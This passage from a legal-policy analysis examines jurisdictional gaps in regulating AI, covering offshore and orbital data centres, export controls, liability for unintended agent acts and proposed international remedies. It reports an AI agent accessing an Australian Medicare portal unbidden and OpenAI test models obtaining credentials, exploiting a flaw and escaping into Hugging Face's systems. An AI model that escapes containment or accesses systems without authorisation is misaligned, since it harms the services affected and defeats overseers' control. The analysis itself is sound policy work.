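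Ships that train AI models at sea are hard to inspect. Shipowners can choose which state's flag to fly, and a small state that earns money from its register may have no officials who understand AI chips. Other states may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only on narrow grounds, such as suspected piracy or slave trading, and training a model is not one of them. Otherwise, they must wait until the ship enters port for fuel or spare parts, or ask the flag state for permission.

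The November rule covers data centres "wherever located", so a supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre on a ship with large Chinese customers. The rule is harder to apply if the operator takes on those customers later. BIS treats such a change as an in-country transfer, which must take place within a foreign country, and a ship at sea may not be in one. BIS could argue that the ship counts as part of its flag state, much as the judges in the Lotus case treated a Turkish ship like Turkish territory, but they did so to decide where a crime had occurred.

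Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction and control over a satellite to the state that registered it. Article VI requires states to authorise and continuously supervise their private companies' activities in space. On paper, this is more than any treaty requires for a data centre on land. Japan, a party to the treaty, would have to supervise a Japanese company that ran chips in orbit, but it has no general treaty duty to supervise the same chips in a data centre in Osaka.

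States wrote that duty with collisions and falling debris in mind, and the treaty does not say whether supervision extends to what a customer computes. The treaty also does not let inspectors visit satellites, because its provision on visits covers only stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The registering state would have to work through the company on the ground, by demanding its records or ordering it to switch the machine off.

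American export law also has an older exclusion for space launches. Launching an item into space does not count as an export under the EAR, while the November rule applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If an American company launches chips from Florida and then rents them to a Chinese customer, BIS may struggle to identify the transfer that needed a licence. The United States could still regulate the company as its own national, but it would need a specific rule to do so. The problem is mostly a future one, since the satellite that the American start-up Starcloud launched in November 2025 carried only one H100.

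### Acts that no person intended

In 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself, accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Australia has jurisdiction over such an event wherever the agent runs, because the portal is Australian, but finding an offence is harder.

Suppose nobody at OpenAI told the agent to go there. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits an offence by causing unauthorised access to restricted data if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. The agent is not a person in law, and the employee who started it intended something else. Under the Code, intention can be attributed to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly permitted an offence, for example through a culture that tolerated it. One unexpected incident would hardly prove that, but the case would be stronger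 against a company that changed nothing after several. The hacking offences in the cybercrime treaties also require intent, so they do not fill the gap.

The attack on Hugging Face raises the same difficulty, and its facts are better documented. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Many reports said the models had gone rogue, but Woodward and Rogoyski object that this hides the human failures of reducing the safeguards and isolating the test poorly.

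Their account suggests that negligence law can still apply. A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care, so a court need not decide what the model or anyone else intended. After the Hugging Face attack, a developer can hardly argue that such an escape was unforeseeable. Damages are less certain, because courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, and a patient may not have lost any money when an agent opened their record.

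Australia's Privacy Act binds foreign companies that do business in the country and requires them to take reasonable steps to protect the personal information they hold. The Act would apply if the agent brought patients' records back to the company's servers, but perhaps not if the agent only opened a page. Since June 2025, Australians can also sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless, so civil law has much the same gap. Legislators could close it by imposing a duty to contain dangerous systems and penalising careless failures to do so, as many countries already do for factories and chemical plants. Woodward and Rogoyski add that regulators concentrate on the terms on which companies release models and neglect how they deploy them. OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test, before release was at issue.

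### Three remedies

Governments could agree on common export lists, make access to chips and markets depend on certified national oversight, or conclude a new treaty. The most detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task.

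| Gap | Common export lists | Access tied to certified oversight | The 2025 draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Little effect while lists exempt published material | Could require tests before release | Limits new models; cannot recall old ones |
| Distillation | Little effect, since answers are hard to list | Could require checks on customers | Limits how much computing the copier may use |
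| Divided computing | Same threshold everywhere, but still no overall count | Could require providers to share records | Strong, if states can find the chips |
| Sea and orbit | Covers delivery of the chips | Puts pressure on the flag or registering state | Strong, if that state joins |
| Unintended acts | None | Could require containment standards | Mostly indirect |

Common control lists are the easiest place to start because governments already use them. If Malaysia controlled the same chips as the United States for the same reasons, it could punish traders it currently has no duty to extradite. But Russia can block changes to the Wassenaar lists, so a smaller group would probably have to agree on new entries first. Common lists would mainly help with chips, the part of the problem that existing law already handles best.

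Certification would depend on a country's whole system of supervision, as the European Union's adequacy decisions do for personal data. A country that licensed its data centres, checked their customers and answered other governments' requests could receive chips freely, while other countries would need a licence for each shipment. BIS's threat to downgrade states that tolerate evasion is a crude version of this, in which the United States alone decides. A shared standard would probably meet less resistance, since Krisch found that governments tolerate foreign rules more readily when these follow an international standard.

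A certificate does not guarantee good oversight. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down decisions that American data protection was adequate. Restrictions on uncertified countries would also need an exception under the GATT. The scheme would give chip-exporting states great power over other countries, unless the countries that had to meet the standard helped write it.

The draft treaty is much stricter. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. By Scher and colleagues' own figures, training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. That is about 2 per cent of the November threshold, low enough that a small hidden cluster could not do much. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years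 to reach 10^24 operations. The rule would deal with divided computing directly, because inspectors would count chips wherever they were.

It would do less about existing models, which the draft deliberately leaves in use. It also would not stop the danger from growing, since better methods let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and would also restrict some AI research, though those restrictions would be far harder to verify than limits on chips.

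The draft treaty relies on the United States and China to lead the coalition, and its drafters accept that the political will does not yet exist. It also provides for disrupting dangerous development if necessary. The coalition could impose sanctions on a state that had not joined and deny it chips, but the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and a treaty cannot remove that protection from states outside it.

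States could adopt the draft's tracking of new chips without its ban on large training runs. A shared register of deliveries would be immediately useful to Malaysia, which does not know who imports its chips.
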